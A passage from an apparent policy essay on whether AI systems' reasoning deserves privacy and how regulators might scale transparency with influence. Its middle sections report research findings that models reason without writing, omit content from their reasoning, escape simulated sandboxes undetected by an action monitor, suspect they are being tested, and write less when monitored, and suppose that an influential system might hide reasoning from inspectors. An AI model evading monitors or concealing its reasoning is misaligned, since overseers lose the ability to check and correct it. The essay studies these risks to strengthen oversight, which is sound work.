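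However, the harm may grow with a deployment's influence. A deployment often gains influence by running more copies, and if each copy has its own privacy interest, reading a fixed share of their reasoning harms more of them. Reading a fixed number of conversations, such as the 300 in the earlier example, avoids this. Weighing the harm against the benefit also assumes that inspectors learn something useful, so the intrusion is harder to justify if written reasoning reveals less.

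A harder objection is that an AI system, unlike an official, cannot turn down its role. But the law already requires disclosures about some people who didn't choose the job, such as officials' spouses and dependent children. Lack of choice therefore doesn't rule out disclosure, though it is a reason to keep it narrow. Revealing a spouse's shareholdings is much less intrusive than revealing everything a mind is thinking.

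A system's consent wouldn't be enough to justify inspecting it, because its developer could train it to agree. If AI systems turn out to have privacy interests, the operator should have to do more to justify inspection. For example, a company that wanted to give its agent a larger budget could first have to show that independent checks on each large purchase would not be enough.

### A rule that relies on reading

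The scheme above assumes that inspecting a system's written reasoning reveals how it makes decisions, which is becoming less true. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

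One test measured the difficulty of the problems a model can solve without writing down its working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The best earlier model managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, though this is hard to sustain over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models do it in ordinary use.

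AISI also tested whether models could escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 that lacked safeguards escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts. The rate was under 15% for earlier models and 32% for a newer model whose developer AISI did not name. The 45% excludes the runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, which were 64% of its total. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

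Models often suspect that they are being tested. In one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility in 96% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. OpenAI has found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning when they know they are being monitored. Models may behave differently when they suspect a test, so the tests that regulators use to score systems could become less reliable too.

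Models will probably keep getting harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models get better at reasoning without writing as they get better at predicting text, and that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase their control over what they write. The paper used both abilities as imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor.

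The most capable models can do the most unseen reasoning, and they are likely to get many of the most influential roles. This is close to the worst possible pattern for proportional transparency. These models are gaining a kind of privacy that nobody decided to give them, while weaker models remain easier to read. A published disclosure rule might make this worse, because an influential system could work out that inspectors were reading its reasoning and write less of it.

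AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. A clear admission in the purchasing agent's reasoning is important evidence for an auditor, but finding nothing suspicious is weaker evidence than it would have been a year earlier. A regulator shouldn't treat it as proof that an influential system is safe.

Reading a system's internals might recover some of what its writing leaves out, but it is the most intrusive option, and researchers can only partly interpret what they find. The sandbox results show that watching actions alone isn't enough either. Unlike ordinary action monitoring, Salfeld-Nebgen's checks don't depend on spotting suspicious behaviour, because they withhold the authority to act until the evidence arrives. But they protect only the actions someone has listed.

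A regulator would at least need to know how much each system's reasoning reveals. Redwood Research (2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report, with outside verification, how far their models' designs may allow the models to reason or communicate without text. Companies would disclose facts about a design, not the thoughts of any particular system, so the reports would barely reduce the system's privacy.

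The regulator could then use the results to limit influence. If auditors couldn't follow how the purchasing agent chose its suppliers, the company would have to keep the agent's spending limit low or accept independent checks on every large order. If a rule only required developers to open their systems' reasoning to inspection, a developer whose system records almost none of its reasoning could comply as easily as one whose system records its reasoning in full. Limiting the influence of systems that inspectors can't understand would give developers a reason to keep their systems' reasoning readable.
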